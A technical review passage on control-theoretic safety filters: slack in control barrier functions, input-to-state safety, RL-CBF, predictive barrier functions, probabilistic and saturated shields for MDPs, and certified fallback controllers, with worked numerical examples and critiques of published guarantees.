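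Control theorists had already studied this set in work on disturbances. In *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*, Kolathaya and Ames (2018) consider a controller whose command meets the barrier condition before a disturbance d is added to it. They call a set input-to-state safe if a slightly larger set is forward invariant, where the enlargement grows with the largest disturbance and vanishes when there is none. Their condition allows ḣ to fall short of the original bound by an amount that depends on the size of d. This shortfall plays the same role as slack, and with a linear α it gives the same formula.

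One example shows that a controller can be safe without being input-to-state safe. The system is ẋ = −x + x²u, and x must stay at or below 2. Setting u = 0 is safe because x then decays towards zero. But if a constant disturbance of 1 is added to the input when x = 2, x grows without limit. Adding a correction of −x² to the controller prevents this. With the correction, x provably stays below 2 + d²/4, where d is the size of the disturbance, so the bound is 2.25 for a disturbance of 1.

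The general method adds a term w·b to the input, where b is the rate at which the input raises h and w is a weight the designer chooses. This term raises ḣ by wb², while a disturbance of size δ lowers it by at most |b|δ. The net effect, wb² − |b|δ, is at least −δ²/(4w). With α(h) = h, the system therefore stays in the set h ≥ −δ²/(4w), and a larger w brings this set closer to the original safe set, h ≥ 0.

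Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions*, show the drawback of a heavy push with an example that amounts to a vehicle keeping a gap of at least one second's travel. Under a disturbance of size 3, raising the weight from 1 to 10 reduces the enlargement from 2.25 to 0.225. But it also increases the vehicle's resting distance without a disturbance, originally 1, from 2 to 11. Alan and colleagues therefore let the weight depend on h, so that the controller pushes hard near the boundary and gently elsewhere, and they apply the method to a cruise controller for a heavy truck. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) uses the same kind of enlarged set for humanoid robots.

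Pushing the system toward safety requires spare control input. Alan and colleagues assume unlimited inputs when they define their barrier functions, so their result does not help a car whose brakes are already at their limit. A slack variable can still relax the constraint in that case, but its size must then be determined another way.

### RL-CBF: one theorem, two guarantees

Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019) use the discrete-time result above in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks*, an influential attempt to guarantee safety while a controller is still learning. In their algorithm, RL-CBF, a reinforcement learning program proposes an action, a neural network adds an approximation of the corrections that earlier versions of the filter made, and a QP adds the smallest further correction that meets the barrier condition.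 A Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches error bars to its estimates, learns the part of the dynamics that the engineers' model omits. The QP enforces the barrier condition for the worst case within those error bars. It also contains slack, with a penalty weight of around 10¹².

Cheng and colleagues write in their abstract that RL-CBF guarantees safety with high probability during learning, whichever learning algorithm proposes the actions. That wording fits the first of two cases in their Theorem 2, in which the largest slack over the safe set is zero. The safe set is then forward invariant with probability 1 − δ, which comes from the error bars. If the largest slack is positive, and the slack does not exceed that value anywhere in the enlarged set, the theorem guarantees only that the enlarged set is forward invariant, with the same probability.

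Cheng and colleagues state in their conclusion that they assume a valid safe set, one that some controller can make forward invariant. Without it, they write, the system may reach states from which it cannot remain safe, and the controller then degrades gracefully. Even a valid set does not guarantee zero slack. Early in training the error bars are wide, and there may be no input that satisfies the QP's condition at their unfavourable end, even if some input would keep the system safe.

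RL-CBF was tested in two simulations, each with two standard learning methods, TRPO and DDPG. In the first, an inverted pendulum had to stay within 1 radian of upright, while the filter's initial model overstated the pendulum's mass and length by 40%. With RL-CBF, the pendulum never left the safe range during training. Under the first policy, it drifted to the edge of the range and the filter held it there. By the end of training, the filter no longer needed to intervene. Without the filter, both learning methods violated the limit severely.

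The second simulation had five cars in a line, with the algorithm controlling the fourth. The hard constraint was a gap of 2 m, and the reward encouraged 3 m. The algorithm had a crude model of its own car's motion and an inaccurate model of the neighbouring cars, and every car's acceleration included random noise. Cheng and colleagues report no safety violations with RL-CBF, even for the DDPG version, which never learned to drive well. Without the filter, almost all trials included collisions, even late in training.

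These results are good evidence that the filter kept the system safe in these two tasks. It is unclear which half of Theorem 2 applied, because neither the main text nor the appendices give any slack values. The safety record is not enough to tell, because a step can relax the constraint and still stay well inside the safe set. For example, at h = 0.5 with η = 0.1, the condition requires the next h to be at least 0.45. A slack of 0.05 would let it drop to 0.40, which is still safe.

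The simulated actuators were also unusually strong. The pendulum's motor could accelerate it about three times as much as gravity ever does, and the appendix allows the cars accelerations of up to 100 m/s², about ten times gravity. Input limits were therefore unlikely to matter. The experiments mostly test the filter with ample power and provide little evidence about how RL-CBF degrades when power is insufficient.

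### What the enlarged-set guarantee takes for granted

The formula −ε/η is valid only if the slack limit holds throughout the enlarged set. Cheng and colleagues define their largest slack as a maximum over the original safe set, then assume in their theorem that the limit also holds over the enlarged set. They do not check this condition for either simulation.

A pendulum with a weak motor shows why it matters. Suppose friction is so heavy that speed can be ignored. In each step, gravity tips the pendulum over by 0.2 sin θ radians, and the motor can pull it back by at most 0.118 radians. The limit is again 1 radian, and η = 0.1.

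| Angle θ | Change at full motor power | Largest change without slack | Slack needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.022 | +0.050 | 0 |
| 0.8 | +0.025 | +0.020 | 0.005 |
| 1.0 | +0.050 | 0 | 0.050 |
| 1.5 | +0.081 | −0.050 | 0.131 |
| 2.1 | +0.055 | −0.110 | 0.165 |
| 2.65 | −0.024 | −0.165 | 0.141 |

Inside the safe set the slack never exceeds 0.05, but this doesn't keep the pendulum within the corresponding limit of 1.5 radians, because it falls faster as it leans further. Starting from 1 radian with the motor at full power, it passes 1.5 radians on the eighth step and keeps falling. The smallest slack limit that holds throughout its own enlarged set is 0.165, and that set extends to 2.65 radians. The resulting guarantee is true, but it allows the pendulum to fall over and hang almost straight down.

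The slack limit must also be known before deployment for anyone to rely on it. In RL-CBF, the slack depends on a Gaussian process that the algorithm retrains after every episode on roughly the latest thousand measurements. The largest slack can therefore change between episodes, and its future values are unknown when training starts. Logging the slack gives a maximum only over the states the system has visited. For example, *V-OCBF* reports that slack stayed close to zero throughout its experiments, which is encouraging but does not limit the slack in the next run.

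To obtain a limit in advance, a designer has to find the worst case over every state in the enlarged set, under the real input limits and the worst permitted model error. Kolathaya and Ames's theorem similarly requires its condition to hold on an open region that contains the safe set. A designer who can do this calculation can usually also check whether the original set ever needs slack, although slack seemed to make that check unnecessary.

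Finally, the enlarged set has to exclude physical harm. The car-following task has enough margin for this, because the constraint is a 2 m gap and a collision happens only when the gap reaches zero. If h is the gap minus 2 m and η = 0.1, any proven slack limit below 0.2 m per step still rules out a collision. The braking car from the earlier examples has no such margin, because its safe set already includes states that end with the car just touching the wall. For that car, an enlarged set h ≥ −0.1 permits a collision, but at no more than 1 m/s. That may be acceptable for a warehouse robot with a rubber bumper but not for a surgical robot. Someone has to translate the enlarged set into distances, speeds and forces to judge whether it is acceptable, because the proof doesn't establish this.

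### The case for graceful degradation

Engineers who add slack usually know that it weakens the safety guarantee. They add it because a hard-constrained filter returns no input when its constraints are infeasible. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, point out that even minor errors in the design assumptions can cause this failure, and that it happens when recovery matters most. Robust designs can still fail this way, because each assumes a maximum or a probability distribution for the disturbances, and a large enough gust or bump will violate that assumption.

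A controller with slack still penalizes constraint violations, which can limit the damage. For the car 0.5 m from the wall at 3 m/s, an exact penalty produces full braking, so the car hits the wall at 2 m/s instead of 3, with less than half the impact energy. A hard guarantee doesn't distinguish between these impacts because both violate the constraint. When the constraint can be met, a controller with an exact penalty behaves the same as one with a hard constraint.

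Outside the safe set, the barrier function h is negative, so the condition ḣ ≥ −α(h) requires h to rise. Xu and colleagues show that if the condition holds on an open region around the safe set, the set attracts nearby states, so a system knocked out of it by a shock will return. They also show that the set stays forward invariant under disturbances that shrink to zero as the state approaches it. A well-chosen barrier therefore tolerates some error, and slack lets the controller use that tolerance.

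Graceful degradation can also mean deciding in advance which constraints to relax. *Run Time Assurance for Simultaneous Constraint Satisfaction During Spacecraft Attitude Maneuvering* (2024) recommends slack only for constraints that have low priority or that the operators can tolerate violating. *Robust Closed-Form Control for MIMO Nonlinear Systems* (2025) proves that its controller always satisfies the hard constraints, widens the soft constraints while they conflict with the hard ones, and restores the original soft constraints within a finite time once the conflict has permanently ended. The proof assumes that the hard constraints can be enforced.

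There is a strong case for building slack into a controller, but the result is harder to call a guarantee, because the violation has no known limit unless someone establishes one. A filter that minimises slack only at the current step may also allow a small violation now that leads to a larger one later, and nothing in its objective ensures that the system will return to satisfying the constraint.

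### Choosing slack so that the system returns

Wabersich and Zeilinger close that gap for predictive safety filters. Such a filter accepts a proposed input only if that input can be the first step of an N-step plan that satisfies all constraints and, as in MPC, ends in a terminal safe set. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) notes that designers therefore don't have to construct a large safe set in advance. The filter instead checks safety online by looking for a plan, but after an unexpected shock there may be no plan that meets the constraints.

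The obvious repair uses two optimisations. The first finds the plan with the smallest total slack, and the second finds the input closest to the proposed one that needs no more slack than that. The second problem always has a solution, which matches the hard filter's whenever the hard filter has one. Wabersich and Zeilinger show why this may not bring the system back within its constraints. Suppose the best plan contains a violation four steps ahead. At the next step the controller can keep the same plan, in which the violation is now three steps ahead and just as large. The total slack has not changed, so the usual proof of convergence fails, because it needs a quantity that falls at every step.

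The first change is to tighten the constraints a little more for each step further into the future. If the original constraint is c(x) ≤ 0, the predicted state i steps ahead must satisfy c(x_i) ≤ −Δ_i, where Δ₀ = 0 and each Δ_i is larger than the one before. Keeping the old plan then reduces the slack. For example, if Δ_i grows by 0.005 per step, a state that needs a slack of 0.020 when it is four steps ahead will need only 0.015 when it is three steps ahead.

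The second change concerns plans that cannot reach the terminal set in time. Wabersich and Zeilinger define this set with a barrier function h_f, which in their sign convention is positive outside the set and which allowed inputs can reduce at every step within a known surrounding region. The amount by which the end of the plan misses the set can therefore shrink too. The first optimisation becomes

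h_PB(x) = minimum of α_f ξ_N + ‖ξ₀‖ + … + ‖ξ_(N−1)‖,

subject to c(x_i) ≤ −Δ_i + ξ_i, h_f(x_N) ≤ ξ_N, non-negative slacks ξ and the usual limits on the input. Here α_f is a weight on the terminal slack. The function h_PB is zero where the tightened problem needs no slack, and positive elsewhere.

Their main theorem states that, for a large enough α_f, h_PB is itself a control barrier function. It falls at every step outside its zero set, so the system converges to states from which the hard filter works again. h_PB also bounds the violations along the way. The current violation is one of the terms in the sum, so while h_PB falls, no later violation can exceed the value h_PB had when the constraints were first relaxed. The controller computes this bound at run time, whereas RL-CBF's enlarged set needs a worst case over all states.

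The theorem has several assumptions:

- The designer must already have a valid terminal barrier function, whose safe set lies inside the tightened constraints.
- The dynamics and constraints must be continuous, and the sets of allowed inputs and softened states must be closed and bounded.
- The system must start in the region where h_PB ≤ α_f γ_f. Here γ_f is a level of h_f below which the terminal barrier function is known to work.
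- The model must be exact from then on, with no further disturbances during recovery.
- The solver must find the true minimum.

The last two are the hardest to secure in practice. For nonlinear systems, even checking the terminal barrier function requires finding global solutions to problems that may also have many local ones. Wabersich and Zeilinger suggest starting the solver from several random points, which makes a correct answer likely but not certain.

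Two simulations demonstrate the method. One is an unstable linear system with a 20-step plan, and the other is a car travelling at about 5 m/s that must stay within 2 m of the centre of its lane, with a 50-step (2.5-second) plan. Both systems started outside the constraints, at the edge of the region the theorem covers, and every run shown converged to the safe set.

A recovery guarantee is useful only if the violation is survivable. The braking-car model represents the wall only as the constraint p ≥ 0, so a car 0.5 m from the wall at 3 m/s could satisfy the recovery theorem by stopping 0.4 m beyond the wall and reversing out, which a real car could not do. The same theorem is useful for a car that strays over a lane marking on an empty road, because the car can safely return to its lane.

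Later work weakens the assumption of an exact model. *Approximate Predictive Control Barrier Functions using Neural Networks* (Didier, Jacobs and colleagues, 2022) replaces the first optimisation with a neural network trained to predict h_PB, because solving two planning problems per step can be too slow for small on-board computers. The paper proves that the system converges to a neighbourhood of the safe set whose size depends on the network's error. *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems* (Didier and Zeilinger, 2024) extends the analysis to continuing disturbances and obtains a form of input-to-state stability, in which larger errors and disturbances leave the system further from the safe set. As with slack, guaranteeing a maximum distance from the safe set requires a limit on the errors.

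Designers can also obtain recovery by building in a margin. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) first computes a set in which the system could stay despite an artificial disturbance, then shrinks it by a constant factor and treats the smaller set as the safe one. Because the system has spare control authority between the two sets, it provably returns to the smaller set from anywhere in the larger one. The drawbacks are a smaller safe set and a filter that intervenes more often, even in normal operation.

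## Shields that always leave some action allowed

Shields for discrete systems softened because random events can leave a system with no action that is guaranteed to be safe. The classical shield allows only actions after which the system can still avoid every violation. A delivery drone that shares its airspace with randomly moving drones may risk a collision whether it flies on, turns or hovers, and the classical shield would then block all three actions.

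Researchers usually model such systems as Markov decision processes (MDPs). An MDP has a finite number of states. The agent picks an action in each state, and fixed probabilities determine the next state. A policy is a rule for picking actions. The risk of an action is the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes that action now and behaves as safely as possible afterwards. Programs called probabilistic model checkers can compute this risk for every state and action if they are given the model.

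A designer could relax the shield by allowing every action whose risk stays below a fixed limit, such as 0.05. But if other drones surround the first drone, the risk of every action may exceed 0.05, and the shield again blocks them all.

### Measuring risk against the safest action

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, replace the fixed limit with a comparison. Their δ-shield allows an action if

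δ × (risk of the action) ≤ risk of the safest action,

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. A larger δ makes the shield stricter. With δ = 1 it allows only the safest actions, and with δ = 0 it allows everything.

This shield can never run out of actions, because the safest action always satisfies its own test. For the same reason, it sets no absolute limit on risk. Suppose the safest action carries a risk of 0.40 and δ = 0.8. An action with a risk of 0.45 passes, since 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.36. The cutoff is the lowest available risk divided by δ:

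| Risk of the safest action | Highest risk allowed with δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.0125 |
| 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 or more | 1 |

The shield is therefore strictest when some action carries no risk. It then blocks every action that carries any risk, as a classical shield would. But if the safest action has a risk of 0.80, the shield blocks nothing.

Jansen and colleagues considered an alternative shield with an absolute risk threshold. It would compute each action's risk on the assumption that the agent makes the worst possible decisions afterwards, and allow only actions below the threshold, which would then hold whatever the agent did later. They point out that such a shield may leave some states with no allowed action and may restrict the agent too much. They also describe loosening their own shield during operation by lowering δ when the agent stops making progress on its task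 and restoring it once progress resumes.

### How acceptable steps add up

At every step, the δ-shield rates each action as if the agent will be careful from the next step onwards. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a sequence of bad choices may therefore violate the safety requirement with high probability.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example that works like a three-stage journey. In each of the first two stages, the agent can take a shortcut with a 0.1 probability of crashing or a detour with none. The third stage has a 0.1 probability of a crash whatever the agent does. The total probability of a crash is therefore 0.1 if the agent takes both detours and 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271 if it takes both shortcuts.

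With δ = 0.5, the shield allows both shortcuts. The first has a risk of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, assuming a detour in the second stage. Half of that is 0.095, which is below the safest action's risk of 0.1. The same calculation allows the second shortcut, because the shield keeps no record of the first.

The definition still gives a weaker guarantee. Each allowed decision can multiply the lowest achievable risk by at most 1/δ. If that risk starts at r, its average after n decisions under the shield is at most r/δⁿ, counting runs that have already crashed as a risk of 1. With r = 0.1 and δ = 0.8, the bound is 0.125 after one decision, 0.195 after three and 0.93 after ten. After eleven it exceeds 1 and no longer limits the risk. The bound is useful for short tasks and for tasks that start with zero risk, where it stays at zero.

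A shield with a memory of the agent's earlier actions could do better. Suppose the limit on total risk for the journey is 0.2. A detour followed by a shortcut has a total risk of 0.19 and is acceptable, while two shortcuts have a total risk of 0.271 and are not. Whether a shortcut is acceptable in the second stage therefore depends on what the agent did in the first.

### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

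Even a shield with a perfect memory faces a limit, which Heck and colleagues prove. They define two properties that a designer would want, for a given limit on the probability of reaching an unsafe state:

- Strong safety means that, whatever policy the agent proposes, the behaviour that results from the shield's corrections stays within the limit.
- Strong permissiveness means that the shield never changes a policy that already stays within the limit.

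A classical shield has both properties when the limit is zero. For every limit strictly between 0 and 1, Heck and colleagues construct an MDP for which no shield has both.

The proof uses only five states. A robot enters a left or a right corridor with equal probability. Each corridor has a safe door and a door that always leads to a crash. The probability of a crash may not exceed 0.5, so the robot may use the crash door in one corridor but not in both. Now suppose its policy is to use the crash door in both, and it is in the left corridor.

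If the shield intervenes on the left, it also intervenes against a robot that would have used the safe door on the right. The two robots have behaved identically so far, so the shield cannot tell them apart. The second robot's total risk is exactly 0.5, so the shield has changed an acceptable policy. If the shield does not intervene on the left, it must intervene on the right to keep the total risk within the limit. It then changes the acceptable policy of a robot that would have used the safe door on the left. Heck and colleagues extend the argument to other limits by adjusting the probabilities.

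A probability limit applies across all the paths the system might take, but a shield observes only the path the system is on. This difficulty would remain even with more computing power or a more accurate model.

### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

A shield must therefore make some assumption about the paths it does not see. Heck and colleagues' optimistic shield treats the agent as perfectly careful on all of them. It keeps a running total of the extra risk the agent has taken on the current path, adding at each step

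(probability of the path so far) × (risk of the choice − risk of the safest choice).

One shield allows choices while the total stays within the limit minus the lowest achievable risk. The pessimistic shield assumes the agent takes as much risk as possible on every other path, so it allows a choice only once the agent has been careful enough on the current path to bring even that worst case within the limit.

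In the three-stage journey with a limit of 0.2, suppose the agent tosses a coin to choose between the shortcut and the detour in the first stage. The optimistic shield has an allowance of 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. The coin toss uses 0.045 of it, so the shield allows it. The pessimistic shield starts from the worst case of 0.271, which the agent must first reduce by 0.071. The coin toss reduces it by only 0.0405, so the shield blocks it.

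The optimistic shield has strong permissiveness but only weak safety, which requires that the choices made so far could belong to some policy within the limit. In the corridor example, this allows a crash with probability 1. Using the crash door on the left adds 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 to the crash probability, which is within the limit, so the shield permits it. The shield permits the crash door on the right for the same reason. With 100 equally likely corridors and a limit of 0.01, each crash door would add exactly 0.01, and the optimistic shield would again allow a crash with probability 1. The pessimistic shield has strong safety, but it may change any choice that could belong to a policy beyond the limit, including harmless ones.

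The δ-shield has neither of these weak properties in general. When δ = 0.8 and the limit and the safest action's risk are both 0.40, the shield allows an action with a risk of 0.45, after which nothing can bring the total risk back within the limit. When the limit is 0.05 and some action has no risk, the shield blocks an action with a risk of 0.05, even if no policy in the model could exceed the limit.

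Heck and colleagues propose saturated shields as a compromise. A saturated shield has strong safety but would lose it if it allowed any additional policy. In the corridor example, one such shield permits the crash door on the left and forbids it on the right. Another permits it with probability up to 0.3 on the left and up to 0.7 on the right, which also gives a total of 0.5. Saturated shields always exist, but there are usually many, so somebody has to choose which acceptable policies to give up.

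The paper shows how to approach a saturated shield from data, though it gives no direct algorithm for computing one. The procedure starts with the classical shield, which allows only the safest actions, and goes through a log of the agent's past choices. For each choice, it computes the worst risk that any agent could cause if the shield also allowed that choice, and adds the choice to the shield only if that risk is within the limit. Every intermediate shield has strong safety, so the designer can stop at any time. The order of the choices affects the result, because allowing one can leave too little room under the risk limit to allow a later one.

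The shield can also learn while the agent operates, but it must wait until an episode ends before granting new permissions. If it updated after every step, a robot in either the left or the right corridor would get permission to use the crash door there. Each update would be safe by itself, but the robot would be certain to crash.

### The experiments

Heck and colleagues compared these shields on four simulated tasks. One is a small grid with slippery cells and a pit, and two are drone deliveries with 1,859 and about 87,000 states. The fourth is a power manager that should serve as many requests as possible before its battery runs out. Each task used a greedy agent that ignored safety, a timid agent trained to prefer safe choices and an agent that acted at random. They tested each agent with three limits, in episodes of 50 steps. They calculated the violation probability exactly with a model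 checker for most shields, but estimated it from simulations for the online and optimistic shields.

In every task, some policy could avoid all risk, so the original δ-shield allowed no risky action and behaved like a classical shield. This kept violations at zero, but on the slippery grid the shield allowed only 2% of the greedy agent's choices. For a more informative comparison, the table compares the shield built from a log with an additive δ-shield, which limits the increase in risk as a difference instead of a ratio. The percentages are the share of the agent's choices that each shield allowed.

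| Task and agent | Limit | Violation probability without a shield | Additive δ-shield | Shield built from a log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management, greedy | 0.01 | 0.479 | 0.479 (100%) | 0.010 (79.2%) |
| Power management, greedy | 0.2 | 0.479 | 0.479 (100%) | 0.097 (90.8%) |
| Small drone task, greedy | 0.01 | 0.240 | 0.001 (21.1%) | 0.010 (21.8%) |
| Small drone task, greedy | 0.2 | 0.240 | 0.240 (100%) | 0.200 (65.6%) |
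| Large drone task, greedy | 0.2 | 0.912 | 0.139 (91.5%) | 0.200 (74.3%) |
| Large drone task, random | 0.05 | 1 | 0.101 (76.4%) | 0.050 (76.5%) |

In the power-management task, the additive δ-shield left the greedy agent's violation probability at 0.479 for all three limits (0.01, 0.05 and 0.2). The shield blocked no actions, so no single choice raised the risk by more than the shield's margin. Over 50 steps, an average increase of about 0.01 per step is enough to reach 0.479.

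The δ-shield met its limit in 24 of the 36 combinations of task, agent and limit. In ten of those 24 it allowed no more than the classical shield, and in four it blocked nothing because the agent was already within the limit. The remaining ten include its best result, on the large drone task, where it reduced the greedy agent's violation probability from 0.912 to 0.139 and still allowed 91.5% of the agent's choices. On that task, the shield built from a log allowed fewer choices and left a higher violation probability. But it is guaranteed to stay within the limit for any agent, while the δ-shield's success depended on the agent.

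That guarantee requires more computation and memory. On the small drone task, the shield that learned online handled about 700 decisions per second, compared with 2,600 for the additive δ-shield. The constructed shields needed up to about 430 megabytes of extra memory, compared with less than 14 for the δ-shields. This overhead is modest for many applications. All of the guarantees also require an exact model of the MDP, which is harder to provide.

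### An agent that declares its risks in advance

The impossibility theorem applies to shields that must work with any agent and know nothing of its plans. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid it by making the agent declare its plans. The agent starts with a risk budget p, the highest permitted probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. With each action, it also declares how much budget it will have in each possible next state. The shield enforces two rules:

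- The average of the declared budgets, weighted by the probability of each next state, must not exceed the current budget.
- No state may receive less than an upper bound on the lowest risk achievable from it.

In the corridor example with p = 0.5, the robot can assign a budget of 1 to the left corridor and 0 to the right. It may then use the crash door on the left but must use the safe door on the right. The declaration gives the shield information that the shields in Heck and colleagues' proof lack, namely what the robot will do in the corridor it does not enter.

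The two rules are enough to keep the total risk at or below p. An unsafe state has a risk of 1, so the agent must assign it a budget of 1. The average budget never grows, so the probability of reaching an unsafe state cannot exceed the initial budget. The shield also always allows at least one action. The agent can take the action that is safest according to the computed bounds and assign each next state the smallest budget allowed. The bounds are constructed so that this never requires more than the current budget. In predictive control, this property is called recursive feasibility.

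Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that when the lowest risks are exact, the best policy under the shield performs as well as the best policy that respects the limit. They tested the method with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on tasks that included a version of Pac-Man with more than 100,000 safety-relevant states and a limit of 0.01. The shielded agent stayed within the limit throughout training in every task. It learned more slowly than an unshielded agent, especially where the quickest route to the goal led past lava.

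The proof has three main conditions. The designer must know the part of the MDP that determines safety, the MDP must be finite, and p must be at least the computed bound on the lowest risk from the starting state. If the safest policy has a risk of 0.1, no budgeting scheme can guarantee a risk of 0.05. The agent must also learn to allocate its budget, so an engineer cannot add this shield to an existing controller as they could a δ-shield.

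### Fixed thresholds with an exception

Two papers from 2026 return to a fixed threshold, θ, and add an exception for states where no action meets it. In those states, the shield allows every action whose risk is within κ of the lowest available risk. With θ = 0.05, κ = 0.01 and a lowest available risk of 0.40, the shield allows risks of up to 0.41. This is tighter than the 0.50 that a δ-shield with δ = 0.8 would allow, but still more than eight times the threshold.

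Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, apply the rule to learning from a fixed set of recorded data. They assume the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. They use the data to compute an interval for each transition probability. All the intervals contain their true values at once with a chosen confidence, which is 90% in the experiments. The shield then uses the worst values within the intervals. They prove that, with this confidence, every action the shield allows has a true risk of at most θ.

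The theorem assumes that every state has an action that meets θ, so it does not cover the states where the κ rule applies, which have no such action. In those states, the shield guarantees only that, with the same confidence, an allowed action's true risk is at most the safest action's worst-case risk plus κ. A designer could compute this bound for every state and report the largest as the threshold that the shield actually enforces.

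Such states may be common when data are scarce. One of the benchmarks has 50 states, each with four actions, and each action has four possible outcomes. By the paper's formula, 100 observations of an action leave a margin of about ±0.22 around each outcome's probability. That benchmark's threshold is 0.2, so worst-case estimates can easily exceed it even where the true risk is low.

Even when every state meets the threshold θ, a policy's total risk can also exceed it. Galesloot and colleagues state that their shield ignores past risk for tractability. They call a policy θ-safe if it uses only actions that the shield allows, even if its total risk is above θ. Suppose an agent accepts a 0.05 probability of a crash in each of 20 steps, and could avoid all further risk after any of them. Each action then has a risk of only 0.05, but the agent crashes with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64 over the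 20 steps.

In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) use the same rule while the agent is still exploring, and recompute the shield every 1,000 episodes as data accumulate. They state that the agent may reach states where the guarantee does not hold. They also plot how often the shield uses the κ exception, which amounts to a relaxation rate. At first the shield uses it most of the time, because with no data every action looks unsafe. In most of their five environments, it uses the exception less than half the time after one or two updates. In a task where an aircraft must avoid another aircraft, the shield keeps using the exception most of the time, and the final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, although θ was 5%.

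Three further choices affect what a reader can conclude from θ in this paper:

- The default method for estimating probabilities converges to the true values eventually, but it has no confidence guarantee for a finite amount of data. An alternative that the paper also tests does have one.
- The agent picks a completely random action in 5% of training steps, without consulting the shield. In a 100-step episode, the probability of at least one such step is 99.4%. Brorholt and colleagues found that without this exploration, the agent sometimes failed to discover better routes.
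- The shield computes risk only over a limited number of future steps. In one task the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding, risky one, each 100 steps long. With a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, 40.1% of the final policy's episodes were unsafe. With 100 steps, none were.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a software library with a similar exception. If no action meets the threshold, its standard shield allows only the least risky ones, which is the κ rule with κ = 0. The paper calls such states dangerous and describes the exception clearly, but it also says that the shield provably enforces the specified threshold regardless of how the environment behaves. That cannot be true in a dangerous state, because every action there exceeds the threshold.

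### The case for relative shields

Supporters of relative shields can reply, as engineers do when defending slack, that taking the least risky action is better than having no action at all. A δ-shield is also easy to compute, works with any agent and lets the agent keep learning. Experiments with these shields have found fewer violations and faster learning.

Jansen and colleagues trained a Pac-Man agent for 300 episodes with and without their shield. The shield raised the share of games won during training from 4% to 84% against one ghost, and from 4% to 40% against two. Against four ghosts, the agent won no games either way, because a shield that computed ten steps ahead could not keep it from being surrounded. Its average score still rose from −129 to 340 with the shield. In a warehouse with several forklifts, shielding the eight crossings nearest the exit raised the success rate from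 16% to 71%. The agent learned faster because it spent less time restarting after collisions.

The newer shields show similar benefits. In Galesloot and colleagues' largest benchmark, the worst 1% of runs with a shield performed better on average than typical runs without one. In a task where Brorholt and colleagues' agent collects rewards near a gravity well, the final policy was unsafe in 99.2% of episodes without a shield and 3.9% with one, although the shielded policy earned less reward. Pranger and Könighofer's shielded agents reached high rewards early in training and had few accidents, while unshielded agents kept having accidents.

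These results are good evidence that relative shields usually help, but they don't establish how much risk remains in a new task. As the power-management case shows, a relative shield may remove none of the risk. A designer who has a model can calculate the remaining risk as the violation probability of the finished agent and its shield together, as Heck and colleagues did to obtain both the 0.479 and the 0.139. This probability is exact for the model, but it applies only to that agent, and the designer must recompute it whenever the agent learns something new.

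## Fallback controllers and proofs that relaxing is never needed

When every action exceeds a shield's risk limit, the shield can still choose the least risky one. But when an optimiser returns no solution, the controller has no actions to choose from and needs a fallback. Some fallbacks preserve the original safety guarantee in full and others preserve none of it, even when they send the motors the same command.

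### What makes a fallback certified

A fallback is certified if its designer has identified a region of states from which it keeps the system safe, and has proved that the system is inside that region whenever the fallback takes over. Common fallbacks have very different regions. For the braking car, they need these distances:

| Fallback | Distance needed at 3 m/s |
|---|---|
| Full braking at 5 m/s² | 0.9 m |
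| Gentle braking at 2 m/s² | 2.25 m |
| Zero input (coasting) | no distance is enough |
| Previous input, held | 0.9 m if it was full braking; no distance is enough if it was coasting |

Full braking at 1.4 m from the wall keeps the car safe, but gentle braking from there lets it hit the wall at 1.8 m/s. Even full braking is certified only if something ensures that braking starts at least 0.9 m from the wall.

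Many published designs do not specify what happens when no safe action remains. In *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022) define a shield that removes every action it has recorded as catastrophic. If no action remains, "some default policy" takes over, which they do not specify. In *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024) object to such defaults because a complex, changing environment may not offer a safe default action.

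*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) sorts methods with hard guarantees by how they change an agent's action. Action replacement swaps an unsafe action for a safe one, which can be a random safe action or the output of a failsafe controller. Action projection computes the closest safe action, as a barrier-based QP does. Action masking lets the agent choose only among safe actions. All three need a safe action in every state the agent can reach, and that action must lead only to states that also have a safe action.

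In their experiments with a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, Krasowski and colleagues computed a set with this property in advance, and none of the three methods violated a constraint. But even a filter with a feasibility proof may need a fallback. Small numerical errors made projection's optimisation problem infeasible, so the researchers had to reuse earlier solutions or switch to a failsafe controller.

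A method can appear in this classification and still relax its constraints. Krasowski and colleagues list RL-CBF under projection and describe it as guaranteeing safety, although its QP contains a slack variable.

### Simplex: switching while recovery is still possible

The Simplex architecture dates from the 1990s, according to *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017). It pairs an unverified advanced controller, which may be a neural network, with a simpler baseline controller that is certified by a proof and serves as the fallback. The advanced controller normally runs the system, and a decision module selects between the two. A state is recoverable if the baseline controller, starting there, can keep the system within its constraints from then on.

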